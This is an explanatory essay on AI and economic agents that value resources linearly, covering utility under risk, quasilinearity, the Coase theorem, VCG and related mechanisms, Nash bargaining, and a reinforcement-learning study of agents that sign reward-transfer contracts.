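# AI agents that value resources linearly: efficient bargaining and its hazards

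## What it means to value resources linearly

An agent is resource-linear when each extra unit of some resource is worth exactly as much to it as the unit before. The resource can be money, computing power, energy or raw matter, and the agent can be a person, a firm or an AI system. Few people are resource-linear, since a thousand dollars matters much more to someone with no savings than to a millionaire. Economists nonetheless assume something close to resource-linearity in much of the theory of auctions and bargaining, because it lets one party compensate another for a loss with a payment of a definite size. AI safety researchers are interested in the same kind of agent because they worry about a future system whose goal could absorb any quantity of resources, and which would stake everything it has on a chance of getting much more.

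Whether such an agent would be easy or dangerous to deal with depends on properties that are easily confused. Most of the terms that distinguish them come from the theory of choice under risk.

### Utility and gambles

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when numbers can represent an agent's choices among gambles. Kaneko and Wooders (2004), in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, state the result with three conditions. First, the agent can rank any two gambles, and its rankings are never circular. Second, for any gamble ranked between two others, the agent is indifferent between it and some mixture of those two. Third, if the agent prefers one gamble to another, it still does when each is mixed with a third gamble in the same proportions. An agent that meets these conditions behaves as if it assigned a number, called a utility, to every outcome and chose the gamble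 with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

These utilities do more than rank outcomes. Any change to the numbers that keeps their order will predict the same choices among sure outcomes, but only multiplying them all by a positive constant and adding another constant will predict the same choices among gambles. The shape of the curve of utility against money therefore describes how the agent chooses among gambles. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives an example. Suppose the step from $10 to $11 adds more utility than the step from $1,000 to $1,001. This implies only that the agent would prefer an even chance of $11 or $1,000 to an even chance of $10 or $1,001, and implies nothing about how hard it would work for the extra dollar. A resource-linear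 agent is indifferent between the two gambles, since each is worth $505.50 on average.

A risk-neutral agent values every gamble at its average amount. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent finds equally good, so for a risk-neutral agent, an even chance of $100 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of $50. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, so its certainty equivalent is lower. In Forethought's example, such an agent takes a sure $40 over the even chance of $100.

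Constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, comes up repeatedly in this subject because its arithmetic is simple. A CARA agent has the utility function u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw), where w is the agent's wealth and α sets how strongly it dislikes risk. With α = 0.01, an even chance of $100 is worth about $38 to the agent, whether it has nothing or a million dollars. Adding a gain g to the wealth w makes the utility 1 − exp(−αw) × exp(−αg). The factor exp(−αw) is the same for every possible gain, so existing wealth drops out of any comparison between gambles.

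CARA utility also has a ceiling, which it approaches but never reaches as wealth grows. An even chance of a prize, however large, is therefore worth less than about 0.69 divided by α, or $69 for α = 0.01. Forethought, which proposes training AI systems towards preferences of this kind, also considers an agent with α ten thousand times smaller. This agent values an even chance of $2,001 at almost exactly $1,000, fifty cents below the average, so it would look risk-neutral in choices of that size. Yet it values an even chance of any prize, however large, at less than $700,000. A claim that an agent is resource-linear should therefore specify a range, because choices over small sums are poor evidence about choices over large ones.

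### Payments

Agents also care about things other than the resource, such as who gets a licence, which project goes ahead, or where a border runs. Let x be the outcome and m the amount of the resource the agent holds. The agent's utility is quasilinear if it has the form v(x) + m, where v(x) is the value of the outcome in units of the resource. If a licence is worth 20 units to the agent, it will trade up to 20 units for it, whether it holds 100 or 1,000. The function v can have any shape, and m need not be money. *Additive rules for the quasi-linear bargaining problem*, for instance, requires only that the resource be divisible and transferable.

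A wealth effect is a change in what an agent would pay for something, caused by a change in its wealth. For example, a collector shows a wealth effect if she would have paid $500 for a painting last year but would pay $5,000 now that she has an inheritance. An agent with utility v(x) + m has no wealth effects.

When two agents both have quasilinear utility in the same resource, a payment of 5 lowers the payer's utility by 5 and raises the receiver's by 5. Game theorists call this condition transferable utility. Kaneko and Wooders describe three voters who choose between two options by majority. The first option is worth 10 each to voters 1 and 2 and nothing to voter 3. The second is worth 15 to voter 3 and nothing to the others. If the voters cannot pay one another, only two results are possible, (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15). If they can, voters 1 and 2 could choose the first option and each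 give 5 to voter 3, for a result of (5, 5, 10), and many other divisions of the 20 are also possible.

The agents in this example transfer money, not utility. Their utility scales match only because each agent's utility is in units of money, so we can't infer from the arithmetic whether a dollar gives voter 3 as much satisfaction as it gave voter 1. Kaneko and Wooders also distinguish transferable utility from permission to make payments, since voters may have the preferences that transferable utility requires even in a country where buying votes is a crime.

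Mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for turning people's reports into outcomes and payments, leans heavily on agents being payable in this way. Two of the conditions that Kaneko and Wooders place on preferences, this time over sure outcomes, make the idea exact:

- For any two outcomes, some amount of money makes up the difference between them.
- If an agent is indifferent between two packages of outcome and money, it remains indifferent when someone adds the same sum to both.

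These two conditions, together with the requirements that the agent can rank all packages and always prefers more money, hold exactly when v(x) + m represents the agent's choices. The proof constructs v by fixing a status quo and letting v(x) be the sum of money that, added to the status quo, would leave the agent as well off as having x. The first condition guarantees that such a sum exists, and the second guarantees that it doesn't depend on the agent's starting wealth. A designer who wants to compensate an agent for a loss therefore needs only one number for each outcome, instead of a different number for each level of wealth.

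The collector always has a price, but it changes with her wealth. An agent with utility v(x) + 1 − exp(−m), where m is its money, may have no price at all, because no amount of money can add more than 1 to its utility. If an outcome lowers v by 2, no payment can compensate the agent for it.

For people and firms, quasilinearity is an approximation that works when payments are small relative to the payer's means. A telecoms company that spends most of its budget on a spectrum licence has less left for masts, which makes the licence worth less to it. Kaneko and Wooders state that the assumption presupposes incomes large relative to the transfers, and that a game requiring larger transfers needs a different theory. For an agent whose utility really was v(x) + m at every scale, the assumption would hold exactly. But the agent and everyone it dealt with would still have budgets, so a payment could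 make up for a loss worth a thousand units only if someone had a thousand units to pay.

### Three properties that are easy to run together

"Linear in resources" can mean that every extra unit of a resource has the same value, that the resource's value adds on to the value of everything else (additive separability), or that the agent is neutral towards risk. An agent can have some of these properties without the others, as the utility functions in the table show. They involve one good that the agent either has (x = 1) or lacks (x = 0). If v is 20 with the good and 0 without it, θ = 0.25, and α = 0.01, every agent in the table would pay 20 units of the resource for the good when it holds 100.

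| Utility function | Top price for the good, holding 100 | Top price for the good, holding 1,000 | Certainty equivalent of an even chance of 100 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(x) + m | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| (1 + θx)m | 20 | 200 | 50 |
| 1 − exp(−α(v(x) + m)) | 20 | 20 | 38 |

The agent with v(x) + m has all three properties. Its price for the good never moves and it values gambles at their average.

The function (1 + θx)m comes from Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2014). Each extra unit of money is worth 1 to an agent without the good and 1.25 to an agent with it, however much money the agent already has. The agent is therefore linear in money and neutral towards gambles in money alone. It is not quasilinear, because having the good changes what money is worth to it. The most it would pay for the good, p, solves (1 + θ)(m − p) = m, so p is a fifth of the money it holds. Economists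 call a good normal if people will pay more for it as they get richer, and most goods are normal.

The interaction also affects how this agent ranks gambles in which both the good and the money are uncertain. Suppose it has an even chance of getting the good. If it has 100 units of money either way, its expected utility is 112.5. If it instead has 200 units when it gets the good and none when it does not, it still has 100 units on average, but its expected utility rises to 125. It prefers to get the money and the good together, even though this leaves it with neither half the time. A quasilinear agent is indifferent, with an expected utility of 110 in both cases. Garratt and Pycia use this preference for bundling to obtain efficient trade between a buyer and a seller in settings where quasilinear traders cannot always achieve it.

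An agent with the utility function 1 − exp(−α(v(x) + m)) makes the same choices as the quasilinear agent when outcomes are certain, because the function is increasing in v(x) + m. The two can choose differently only when there is risk. Kaneko and Wooders write the general case as φ(v(x) + m), where φ is any increasing function. Here v determines the ranking of sure outcomes, and the shape of φ determines the agent's entire attitude to risk. To make φ linear, they need one more axiom, which is that with the outcome x fixed, an even chance of two sums of money is exactly as good as their average. This implies that φ at the midpoint of any two numbers is the average of its values at those numbers, and the only increasing functions with this property are straight lines.

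So risk neutrality is an extra assumption on top of payability. The CARA agent in the table is risk-averse but perfectly payable. If it faces an even chance of losing 100 units, it needs a sure payment of about 62 to be as well off as before, while a risk-neutral agent needs 50. Neither figure depends on wealth.

Kaneko and Wooders offer a reason to expect the two properties to go together. If an agent repeatedly faces the same kind of situation, and can freely borrow and lend amounts that are small relative to its income, it can smooth out good and bad years and need only care about the average. This is a sensible account of an insurance company, but it gives no reason to expect an agent to be neutral towards a single gamble for everything it owns, because if it loses, it has no later years to average the loss over.

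Separability does not guarantee a constant value either. UBC's mechanism design slides, *Revelation Principle; Quasilinear Utility*, define quasilinear utility more loosely than above, as u(x) − f(p), where p is the payment and f is any strictly increasing function, including a curved one. Garratt and Pycia mention a similar agent with utility θx + log(1 + m), where m is its money. The good adds the same amount to the agent's utility however rich it is, but each further unit of money adds less than the last, so a rich agent gives up more money for the good. With θ at 0.223, it would pay about 20 when it holds 100 and about 200 when it holds 1,000. Readers therefore need to check whether an author who uses the word "quasilinear" means f to be linear. In most of the bargaining literature it is, and the strong results depend on it.

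### Resources as ends and as means

None of these functions shows why the agent wants the resource. It might want it for its own sake or as a means to something else. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether trade between people with different values could lead to a good future, illustrates the difference. Alice wants to own as many books as possible, while Bob wants books because he finds it useful to be well read. Alice will probably end up with far more books, including many she never opens, because Bob has no use for more than he can read.

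An agent that values resources only as a means may never have enough of them, depending on its goal. The standard example in AI safety is a system that wants only to make paperclips, and Forethought uses it to derive resource-linearity from a goal that does not mention resources. The derivation has three premises. The system is risk-neutral in paperclips, so it values a gamble at the average number of clips. It correctly believes that each additional unit of resources makes one more clip. And it is minimally rational, in that it picks whatever it believes serves its goal better. The system therefore values an even chance of 100 units or nothing at 50 clips, the same as a guaranteed 50 units. This makes it risk-neutral in resources, even though it wants them only for making clips.

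An agent's attitude to risk in resources depends on how resources convert into what it wants as well as on the goal itself, so an engineer who knew only the goal could not predict it. Suppose the goal stays fixed but clips get harder to make as the easy ore runs out, so that the number of clips is the square root of the resources spent. An even chance of 100 units now yields 5 clips on average, the same number that 25 units would yield for certain, so the system is strongly risk-averse in resources. Suppose instead that building a factory takes 50 units and each further unit makes one clip. An even chance of 100 units then yields 25 clips on average. Making 25 clips for certain would take 75 units, so the system prefers the gamble to any certain amount below 75.

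If a paperclip maker can always turn each unit of resources into the same number of clips, it will make the same choices between gambles in resources as an agent that values resources linearly for their own sake. Their choices differ only when this conversion fails. Computing time that the paperclip maker cannot turn into clips is worthless to it as payment, even if its preferences look linear, while an agent that values computing time for its own sake would accept it at full value.

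### What two such agents have to trade

Suppose two agents are both linear in the same resource, and the resource is fungible, meaning any unit is as good as any other. When one agent gives the other a unit, the giver loses exactly as much as the receiver gains, measured in the resource. Whether they split 100 units 50 and 50 or 90 and 10, the total is the same, so they can't both gain by trading the resource for itself. If they agree about the odds, neither has a reason to compensate the other for taking on a risk, because neither minds risk.

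Two linear agents can gain from trade only if they convert resources at different relative rates. Suppose each holds 10 tonnes of iron and 10 of copper. The first makes 3 units of what it wants from a tonne of iron and 1 from a tonne of copper, and the second makes 1 from iron and 3 from copper. Working alone, each ends up with 40 units. If they swap so that the first has all the iron and the second all the copper, each ends up with 60. Now suppose the first made 6 from iron and 2 from copper, while the second made 3 and 1. The first would be twice as productive, but they would gain nothing by swapping, because both would get three times as much from iron as from copper.

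Forethought lists several such differences that could persist even in a technologically mature society. Groups may value different natural resources, value the same resources in different locations, or differ in how soon they want them. The essay also describes hybrid goods, which are single uses of resources that serve two sets of values at once. For example, a society whose members are both blissful and wise would satisfy both a hedonist and someone who values wisdom. In an example from Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, animal welfarists and deep ecologists can either fight for control, with an expected value of 50 to each side, or compromise. If they compromise, the welfarists agree to use the methods of reducing wild-animal suffering that do the least damage to what the ecologists care about, and each side gets 60 for certain.

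Forethought nonetheless doubts that parties who are linear in resources and do not discount the future would gain much from trade. If each party's best use of a unit of matter is very specific, a compromise use will probably be poor for both, and each does about as well by keeping its own share. The essay adds that similar values can make this worse. Two people who agree that worship matters most, but disagree about which god, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. This is a conjecture about what future agents will want, and it could be wrong, since any difference in ratios yields some gain, as the example of the two metals shows. Even agents with identical conversion rates can gain from a bargain if the alternative is a fight that would destroy part of the resource, because they can divide the part that the fight would have destroyed.

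## How payments let resource-linear agents agree efficiently

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, both want exclusive use of a dataset. A would give up 80 hours of compute for it, and B would give up 60. Both have utility that is quasilinear in compute, so A's utility is the number of hours it holds, plus 80 if it gets the dataset.

Without payments, the agents can give the dataset to A, for gains of 80 and 0, or to B, for gains of 0 and 60. They can also toss a coin for it, which is worth 40 to A and 30 to B on average. With payments, A can take the dataset and give B 35 hours, so that A gains 45 and B gains 35, and both prefer this to the coin toss. By varying the payment, they can reach any pair of gains that adds up to 80. On a graph with A's gain on one axis and B's on the other, these pairs lie on a straight line, which economists call the frontier because no possible agreement lies beyond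 it. If B takes the dataset, the gains add up to only 60, so for every agreement in which B takes it, there is another in which A takes it and both gain more.

Payments let the agents decide separately who uses the dataset and how much each of them gains. They compare 80 with 60 to decide who uses it, and they choose a payment to divide the gains. Without payments, a single decision settles both, and B can gain only by pushing for the outcome with the lower total.

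Payments in a common resource also remove an obstacle to barter. Lü (2025), in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, models an economy with a finite number of indivisible items, in which two agents swap items whenever both prefer the result. Lü proves that the swapping always ends, since the agents can distribute the items in only finitely many ways and never return to an earlier distribution. But it can end while an exchange that would benefit everyone is still possible. Suppose one agent has data and wants energy, another has energy and wants compute, and a third has compute and wants data. A three-way exchange would benefit all of them, but no two of them can make a swap that both want. If all three valued some common resource, each could use it to buy what it wanted.

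### Coase's argument

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely will find the best outcome whatever the law says about who is liable. He was responding to the conventional view, which Lü describes, that governments should tax activities that harm third parties. *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) gives the example of a cattle-raiser whose herd strays onto a neighbouring farm and destroys crops, with a bigger herd doing more damage. Suppose an extra steer would earn its owner $50 and destroy $30 of crops. If the owner is liable, he keeps the steer, pays the farmer $30 and is $20 ahead. If he isn't liable, he still keeps it, because the farmer would pay at most $30 to be rid of it. If the steer would instead earn $30 and destroy $50 of crops, the owner would give it up in both cases.

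The same reasoning applies to the dataset. If A owns it, B offers at most 60 hours and A refuses. If B owns it, A can offer between 60 and 80 hours, and B accepts. Either way, A uses it. *Great Economists of the Past*, a set of lecture slides on Coase, compares several ways of bargaining over a sale like this. If the seller can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the price here is 80, and if the buyer can, it is 60. If they alternate offers, the price depends on which of them is more impatient. The bargaining procedure changes the price but not who uses the dataset.

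This argument combines two claims that need different assumptions. Medema (2020) separates them in a history of what economists now call the Coase theorem. The first is that if agents are rational and bargaining costs nothing, they will use resources efficiently, whoever starts with the rights. Efficiently here means that no further deal could benefit one agent without hurting another. The second, stronger claim is that agents will end up using resources in the *same* way whoever starts with the rights. Medema's version of this claim requires utility functions to be "uniformly affine in private goods". For example, an extra hour of compute may be worth more under some outcomes than others, but it must be worth the same to every agent, rich or poor. Quasilinear utility is the simplest case.

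An agent for which the dataset multiplies the value of compute by 1.25, like the traders in Garratt and Pycia's model, violates this condition. Suppose A and B are both like this, and A holds 400 hours while B holds 360. A would pay at most 80 hours for the dataset, but if it already owned the dataset, it would not sell for less than 100. For B the two figures are 72 and 90. Neither agent would pay the other's minimum price, so whoever starts with the dataset keeps it. Both outcomes are efficient, since no sale would benefit both agents, but which one occurs depends on who owned the dataset first.

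Medema adds that agents' wealth must not limit the values they can express. If quasilinear A has only 50 hours, it can't buy the dataset from B for 60, even though the dataset is worth 80 hours to A.

Economists still disagree about whether quasilinearity is necessary for the stronger claim. Hurwicz (1995), in *What is the Coase Theorem?*, argued that it is. Chipman and Tian (2012), in *Detrimental Externalities, Pollution Rights, and the “Coase Theorem”*, re-examine his model, in which a polluter and a person harmed by the pollution trade legal rights to pollute for money. They question his result and show that a different condition is necessary and sufficient. They and Hurwicz disagree partly about which pairs of agents the theorem should cover. Hurwicz had found a pair with cubic utility functions that always settled on the same amount of pollution, but he set it aside because choosing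 one agent's function restricted the choice of the other's. Chipman and Tian reply that the amount of pollution can stay the same only if the functions are related in some way, and that this doesn't imply any psychological link between the two people.

Suppose the polluter would pay more for the right to pollute as it gets richer. For such a relation to hold when a change in rights moves money from the victim to the polluter, the victim's price for clean air must rise by exactly as much as the polluter's price for polluting, even though the victim is now poorer. Quasilinear agents don't need preferences that offset each other like this. Two particular agents of another kind could have them, but a designer who doesn't know in advance which agents will take part can't rely on it.

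Even quasilinear agents can have trouble agreeing when there are more than two of them. Chipman and Tian note that their analysis covers a single victim, because a second would be tempted to let the first pay for clean air. Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen also objected in 1981 that no agreement may be safe from a better offer. Kaneko and Wooders' three voters, any two of whom can impose either option, illustrate this. If voters 1 and 2 choose the first option and keep 10 each, voter 3, to whom the second is worth 15, can offer voter 1 a payment of 12 to switch. Voter 2 can then offer voter 1 a payment of 3 to switch back, which gives voter 1 a total of 13. Voter 3 can then make an offer to voter 2, who has only 7 left. Payments make the best total available, but they also make it easier to lure members away from any coalition, and however the voters divide the 20, some pair can do better.

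### When the agents don't know each other's values

William Samuelson, an economist who studied bargaining under private information, notes that Coase's argument assumes agents know each other's utility functions. Suppose instead that A and B each know only their own value for the dataset, and that each considers every value between 0 and 100 hours equally likely for the other, whatever its own value is. Neither owns the dataset, and the operator who runs both agents decides who gets it. If the operator asked for their values and gave the dataset to the agent with the higher report, both would report 100.

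The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism gives agents a reason to report their values honestly. The operator chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value, and each agent pays the loss that its presence causes the others. Without A, B would have received the dataset, which it values at 60, so A pays 60. Without B, A would still have received the dataset, so B pays nothing. With a single item, this is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

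Honesty is optimal because A's report affects only whether it wins, while B's report sets the price. If A reports 70 instead of 80, it still wins and pays 60. If it reports 50, it loses the dataset and a gain of 20. B could win by reporting 90, but it would have to pay 80 for something worth 60 to it. More generally, each agent's gain equals its own value for the chosen outcome, plus the others' reported value for it, minus an amount that the agent can't influence. So the agent wants the outcome with the highest sum of those two values, and the operator picks it if the agent reports truthfully.

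However, the 60 hours have to go to someone other than A and B. If the operator passed them on to B, B would have a reason to report 79 and collect 79. No cleverer scheme of payments between the two can avoid this, as a short argument shows. Let a and b be the two reports. For honesty to be A's best choice whatever B reports, A must pay exactly b more when it wins than when it loses, so it pays some amount h(b) when it loses and h(b) + b when it wins. In the same way, B pays k(a) when it loses and k(a) + a when it wins. If nothing leaves the pair, the payments sum to zero:

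- When A wins, h(b) + b + k(a) = 0. For b = 60, this must hold whether a is 80 or 90, so k can't depend on a. If we write its constant value as −c, then h(b) = c − b.
- When B wins, h(b) + k(a) + a = 0. With the values just found, this reduces to a = b, which is false whenever B's report is the higher one.

The loss is large with only two agents. When two values are drawn evenly from 0 to 100, the higher averages 66.7 and the lower 33.3, so A and B on average hand over half of what the dataset is worth to them.

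Under VCG, honesty is an agent's best choice whatever the other agent reports, so it doesn't need to estimate the other's value. Its attitude to risk doesn't matter either, so any agent whose utility is an increasing function of v(x) + m reports honestly, including a CARA agent.

VCG does need agents to have no wealth effects, except when a single item is for sale, because each bidder can then report the most it would pay. Wealth effects cause trouble when an agent has to compare several outcomes with different prices. Suppose an agent with 400 hours would pay up to 100 for a large dataset, which multiplies the value of its compute by 4/3, and up to 80 for a small one, which multiplies it by 1.25. The others' reports set a price of 24 for the large dataset and zero for the small one. Based on the agent's reports, the operator assigns it the small dataset, since 80 is more than 100 − 24. But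 the agent would rather have the large one, because 376 × 4/3 is about 501, while 400 × 1.25 is 500. It has more compute left than its reports implied, so it would pay more to upgrade, and it would have done better to exaggerate its value for the large dataset.

*Great Economists of the Past* points out another weakness. If B always bids 0 and A always bids 100, neither can gain by changing its bid, even when the dataset is worth more to B. Bidding its true value never leaves an agent worse off than bidding this way, and sometimes leaves it better off, so careful agents should avoid this outcome. Still, designers can't judge an auction by its best equilibrium alone.

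### Keeping the payment within the pair

In the 1970s, Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, found a way to avoid losing the payment. Under their expected-externality mechanism, each agent pays the other the loss it would cause on average, given what the operator knows about the distribution of values, instead of the loss it actually causes.

Without A, B would always get the dataset, which is worth 50 to it on average. If A reports r, B gets the dataset only when its value is above r, which is worth (100² − r²)/200 to B on average. A's report therefore lowers B's average gain by r²/200, and A pays B that amount. With reports of 80 and 60, A pays B 32 and B pays A 18, so A's net payment is (80² − 60²)/200 = 14 hours. A gains 66 and B gains 14, so together they keep the full 80.

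Suppose A's true value is v, it reports r, and it expects B to be honest. It wins with probability r/100, so its expected gain is

v × r/100 − r²/200 + (what B pays A).

The last term depends only on B's report. The rest increases with r until r = v and then decreases, so A's best report is r = v. The payment r²/200 also equals what A would pay on average under VCG, where A would win with probability r/100 and pay r/2 on average when it won. The expected-externality mechanism charges A that average up front. Because the charge doesn't depend on B's actual report, B can receive it without gaining a reason to inflate that report.

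No agent ends up worse off by taking part, because the winner never pays more than half of what the dataset is worth to it and the loser never makes a net payment. But if one of the agents already owned the dataset, private information could block an efficient trade. Garratt and Pycia trace this obstacle to the assumption of quasilinear utility.

The Toulouse School of Economics' course on incentives classes VCG among the rules that make honesty optimal for each agent whatever the others do, and d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's mechanism among those that make honesty optimal given each agent's beliefs about the others. The second guarantee is weaker, and it depends on two conditions that VCG does not need.

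First, the agents must share the operator's beliefs. Suppose A is sure that B's value can't be above 50. A then expects to win for certain by reporting just over 50, giving up about 12.5 hours instead of 32. If A does this and B's value is actually 60, B gets the dataset, although A values it more.

Second, the agents must be risk-neutral, because A's calculation uses an average over B's possible values. Suppose A is a CARA agent with α = 0.01 and B is honest. A's worst case is paying a large amount and still losing the dataset, so it will pay a bit more to make this less likely. If A's value is 80, its best report is about 88. If B is a linear agent with a value of 85, the dataset then goes to A, who values it less. Wealth effects don't cause this failure, since a CARA agent has none.

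### Side bets

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that risk-neutral agents will reveal their values for almost no net payment if those values are correlated. Suppose each agent's value is either 60 or 80, and the two values match three times out of four. Each agent reports its value and makes a bet with the operator, winning 10 hours if the other agent reports the same value and losing 30 if the other reports a different one.

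An honest agent wins this bet three times out of four and breaks even on average. An agent that misreports its value matches the other's honest report only one time in four and loses 20 hours on average. The bet therefore cancels any gain of up to 20 hours from lying about the dataset, and the operator can raise the stakes to cancel a larger gain. An honest, risk-neutral agent is indifferent to the size of the stakes because it still breaks even on average. A seller can use such bets to charge every bidder nearly its full value.

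The bet works only because an agent's own value is evidence about the other's. When the values are independent, as they were above, a liar and an honest agent have the same chance of a match. When the correlation is weak, the stakes must be very large. If the values match 51 percent of the time, a fair bet that makes a liar lose 20 hours on average has to pay 490 hours for a match and charge 510 for a mismatch, while the dataset being allocated is worth at most 80.

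A linear agent would accept such a bet if it could cover the loss. To a CARA agent with α = 0.01, the first bet is as bad as a certain loss of 1.6 hours, and the second is as bad as a certain loss of about 439 hours. So this mechanism depends on risk neutrality much more than the expected-externality mechanism does. It also requires agents to have large reserves and everyone to agree about the correlation to within a percentage point. Economists often treat the mechanism as a sign that the standard assumptions are too strong, although an AI system that was linear in compute would satisfy one of them, risk neutrality.

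### How attitudes to risk affect the division

Risk attitudes also matter for the second question, how to divide the gain. The most widely used answer is John Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximises the product of the agents' utility gains over having no agreement. *Great Economists of the Past* lists the conditions that only this solution meets. Neither agent does worse than without an agreement, and no alternative would be better for both. Agents in identical positions get identical shares. Removing options the agents would not have chosen, or rescaling either agent's utility, leaves the result unchanged.

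If two linear agents divide 100 units, and neither gets anything without an agreement, they maximise the product of their utilities, x(100 − x), by taking 50 each. If one is instead risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of its share, the product becomes x√(100 − x), which is highest when the linear agent gets 66.7 units and the risk-averse agent gets 33.3.

The linear agent gets the larger share because the risk-averse agent fears a breakdown more. At an even split of 100 units, one more unit is a 2 percent gain for the linear agent, so it would accept up to about a 2 percent chance of losing everything to get it. Giving up that unit would reduce the other agent's utility by only about 1 percent, so it would rather concede than face the same chance of a breakdown. The two percentages are equal, at 1.5, when the linear agent gets 66.7 units and the other gets 33.3.

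The linear agent's advantage over an agent whose utility has a ceiling grows with the amount at stake. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 gets 44 of 100 units when bargaining with a linear agent, but only about 457 of 10,000, because at that point it's already close to its utility ceiling and has little reason to hold out for more.

The division therefore rewards agents for being linear or seeming so. If the square-root agent could pass as linear, it would get 50 units instead of 33.3. Nash's solution assumes that both agents know each other's utility functions, but an agent has a reason to hide its attitude to risk if it can. Other procedures reward different traits. When one side makes a single final offer, for example, the other does best to accept anything better than nothing, whatever its attitude to risk.

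Differences in risk attitude also create gains from trade that two linear agents wouldn't have. A 50% chance of 100 units is worth 50 units to a linear agent but only 25 to the square-root agent. If the square-root agent sells that chance to the linear agent for 37.5 units, each gains 12.5 units by its own valuation. The linear agent is acting as an insurer, and it needs to have the 37.5 units in hand to pay for the trade.

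The two agents can make a similar deal when they don't know how much there will be to share. Suppose they have agreed to split a resource equally, and there is an equal chance of 50 or 150 units. The square-root agent would get 25 or 75 units, which it values as much as 46.7 for certain. If it instead gets 48 units in either case, the linear agent is left with 2 or 102, which is 52 on average instead of 50. Both prefer this deal, though the linear agent bears all the risk.

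### Weighted sums

Another way to combine two agents' goals is to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, as a system built to serve both might do. This usually gives sensible compromises when the utilities are concave, meaning that each extra unit is worth less than the last. For example, if two agents whose utility is the square root of their resources divide 100 units, with weights of 1.01 and 1, they get about 50.5 and 49.5.

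If both agents are linear, the weighted sum is 1.01x + (100 − x), which is highest when the first agent gets all 100. If the weights are equal, every division gives the same sum, so the rule doesn't determine whether to split evenly or give one agent everything. No choice of weights can single out an even split, because the frontier is a straight line with no bulge in the middle.

There is also no obvious way to set the weights. Measuring A's compute in minutes instead of hours multiplies its utility by 60 without changing any of its choices, but under equal weights it would give A everything. To avoid this, we could weight each agent by the resources it brings to the agreement. If A brings 101 units and B brings 100, A gets all 201. But if someone offered beforehand to give A one more unit and B three more, A should refuse, because B would then have 103 units to A's 102 and would get everything.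 Guaranteeing each agent at least what it brought would prevent this, but any gain from cooperating would still go entirely to the agent with the larger weight.

Nash's solution avoids giving everything to one agent because it maximises the product of the agents' gains, which is zero if either gains nothing. But an agent that values the resource linearly is indifferent between a coin toss for all 100 units and 50 units for certain. So if two such agents faced a rule that gave everything to the one with the larger weight, they could make it fair in expectation by drawing lots for that weight.

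### Learning agents that can sign contracts

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Agents trained this way are close to the agents of the theory if they can transfer reward to one another, because each maximises its average total reward over time and a transfer takes from one exactly what it gives to the other. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) tested whether payments would lead such agents to cooperate.

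In one setup, an agent proposes a contract before the game starts. The contract specifies how much reward the agents will transfer to each other in each situation, and the transfers sum to zero. If any agent vetoes the contract, they play the original game. If everyone accepts, they can still act as they like, but the transfers change their rewards.

The first example is the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets −1, and if both defect, each gets −2. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, so both defect and get −2. Suppose they sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5. A player who defects against a cooperator now gets −1.5, which is worse than the −1 from cooperating. A player who cooperates against a defector also gets −1.5, which is better than the −2 from defecting.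 Both therefore cooperate, and since each expects −1 with the contract and −2 without it, both have a reason to sign.

The agents need to commit to the payments in advance, because an agent that has already received help has no reason to pay for it. Christoffersen and colleagues contrast such contracts with gifting, in which agents can hand over reward at any time but can't bind themselves to do so. Gifting therefore can't change which outcomes are stable.

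Christoffersen and colleagues also prove a general version of Coase's conclusion. It applies to any game in which all agents see the full state, one agent proposes a contract, and contracts can be detailed enough and involve large enough transfers. If every agent acts in its own interest at each point, the proposer offers a contract under which everyone plays to maximise the total reward. The proof also shows that the proposer keeps the whole gain, because each of the other agents accepts a contract that leaves it as well off as it would have been without one.

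The experiments covered five games, with two, four and eight agents and five training runs for each setup. Two were single-move games, the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the public goods game, each agent decides how much of one unit to invest, and each unit invested returns 1.2, split equally among the group. With eight agents, an agent gets back only 0.15 of each unit it invests, so it keeps its money. The contract made each agent pay the others in proportion to what it held back. Full investment becomes worthwhile once this charge exceeds 0.85 per unit, and the agents could set it as high as 1.2.

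The other three games took place in simulated environments:

- In Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, which earns no reward. The contract let the other agents pay up to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed, while an apple was worth 1.
- In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly where agents have picked too many. An agent that picked one in a sparse area had to pay the others up to 10.
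- In Emergency Merge, an ambulance loses 100 for every step it is stuck behind slower cars, and each car loses only 1 for every step of its own delay. The ambulance could pay the cars to let it through.

Christoffersen and colleagues compared agents that could sign contracts with agents trained separately, agents that could make gifts, and a single controller trained to maximise the total reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that could sign contracts reached the best possible total in groups of two, four and eight, while agents that trained separately or could make gifts remained in the bad equilibrium.

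Standard training with contracts did less well in the harder versions of Cleanup, where agents had to learn how to play under a contract while also learning which contracts to propose. The researchers therefore split the training into two phases. For the first nine-tenths, the agents played under randomly chosen contracts, and then they learned what to propose and accept. With this method, contracting matched or beat the single controller in almost every case in the three simulated environments. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where separate training did best because the agents had so much space that they rarely got in each other's way. In the public goods game, the two-phase method fell short of the single controller, though standard training with contracts did not. The controller's score is not necessarily the highest possible, because the controller must search a space of joint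 actions that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

These results are good evidence that self-interested learners can reach efficient agreements when payments are possible, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers wrote the form of each contract by hand, and the environment enforced it automatically, so no agent could take a payment and then break its promise. The agents had no private values to hide, and their utility was linear in the transferred reward because training maximised reward. The experiments therefore test Coase's argument in nearly the setting where it should hold, and provide little evidence about agents with different information.

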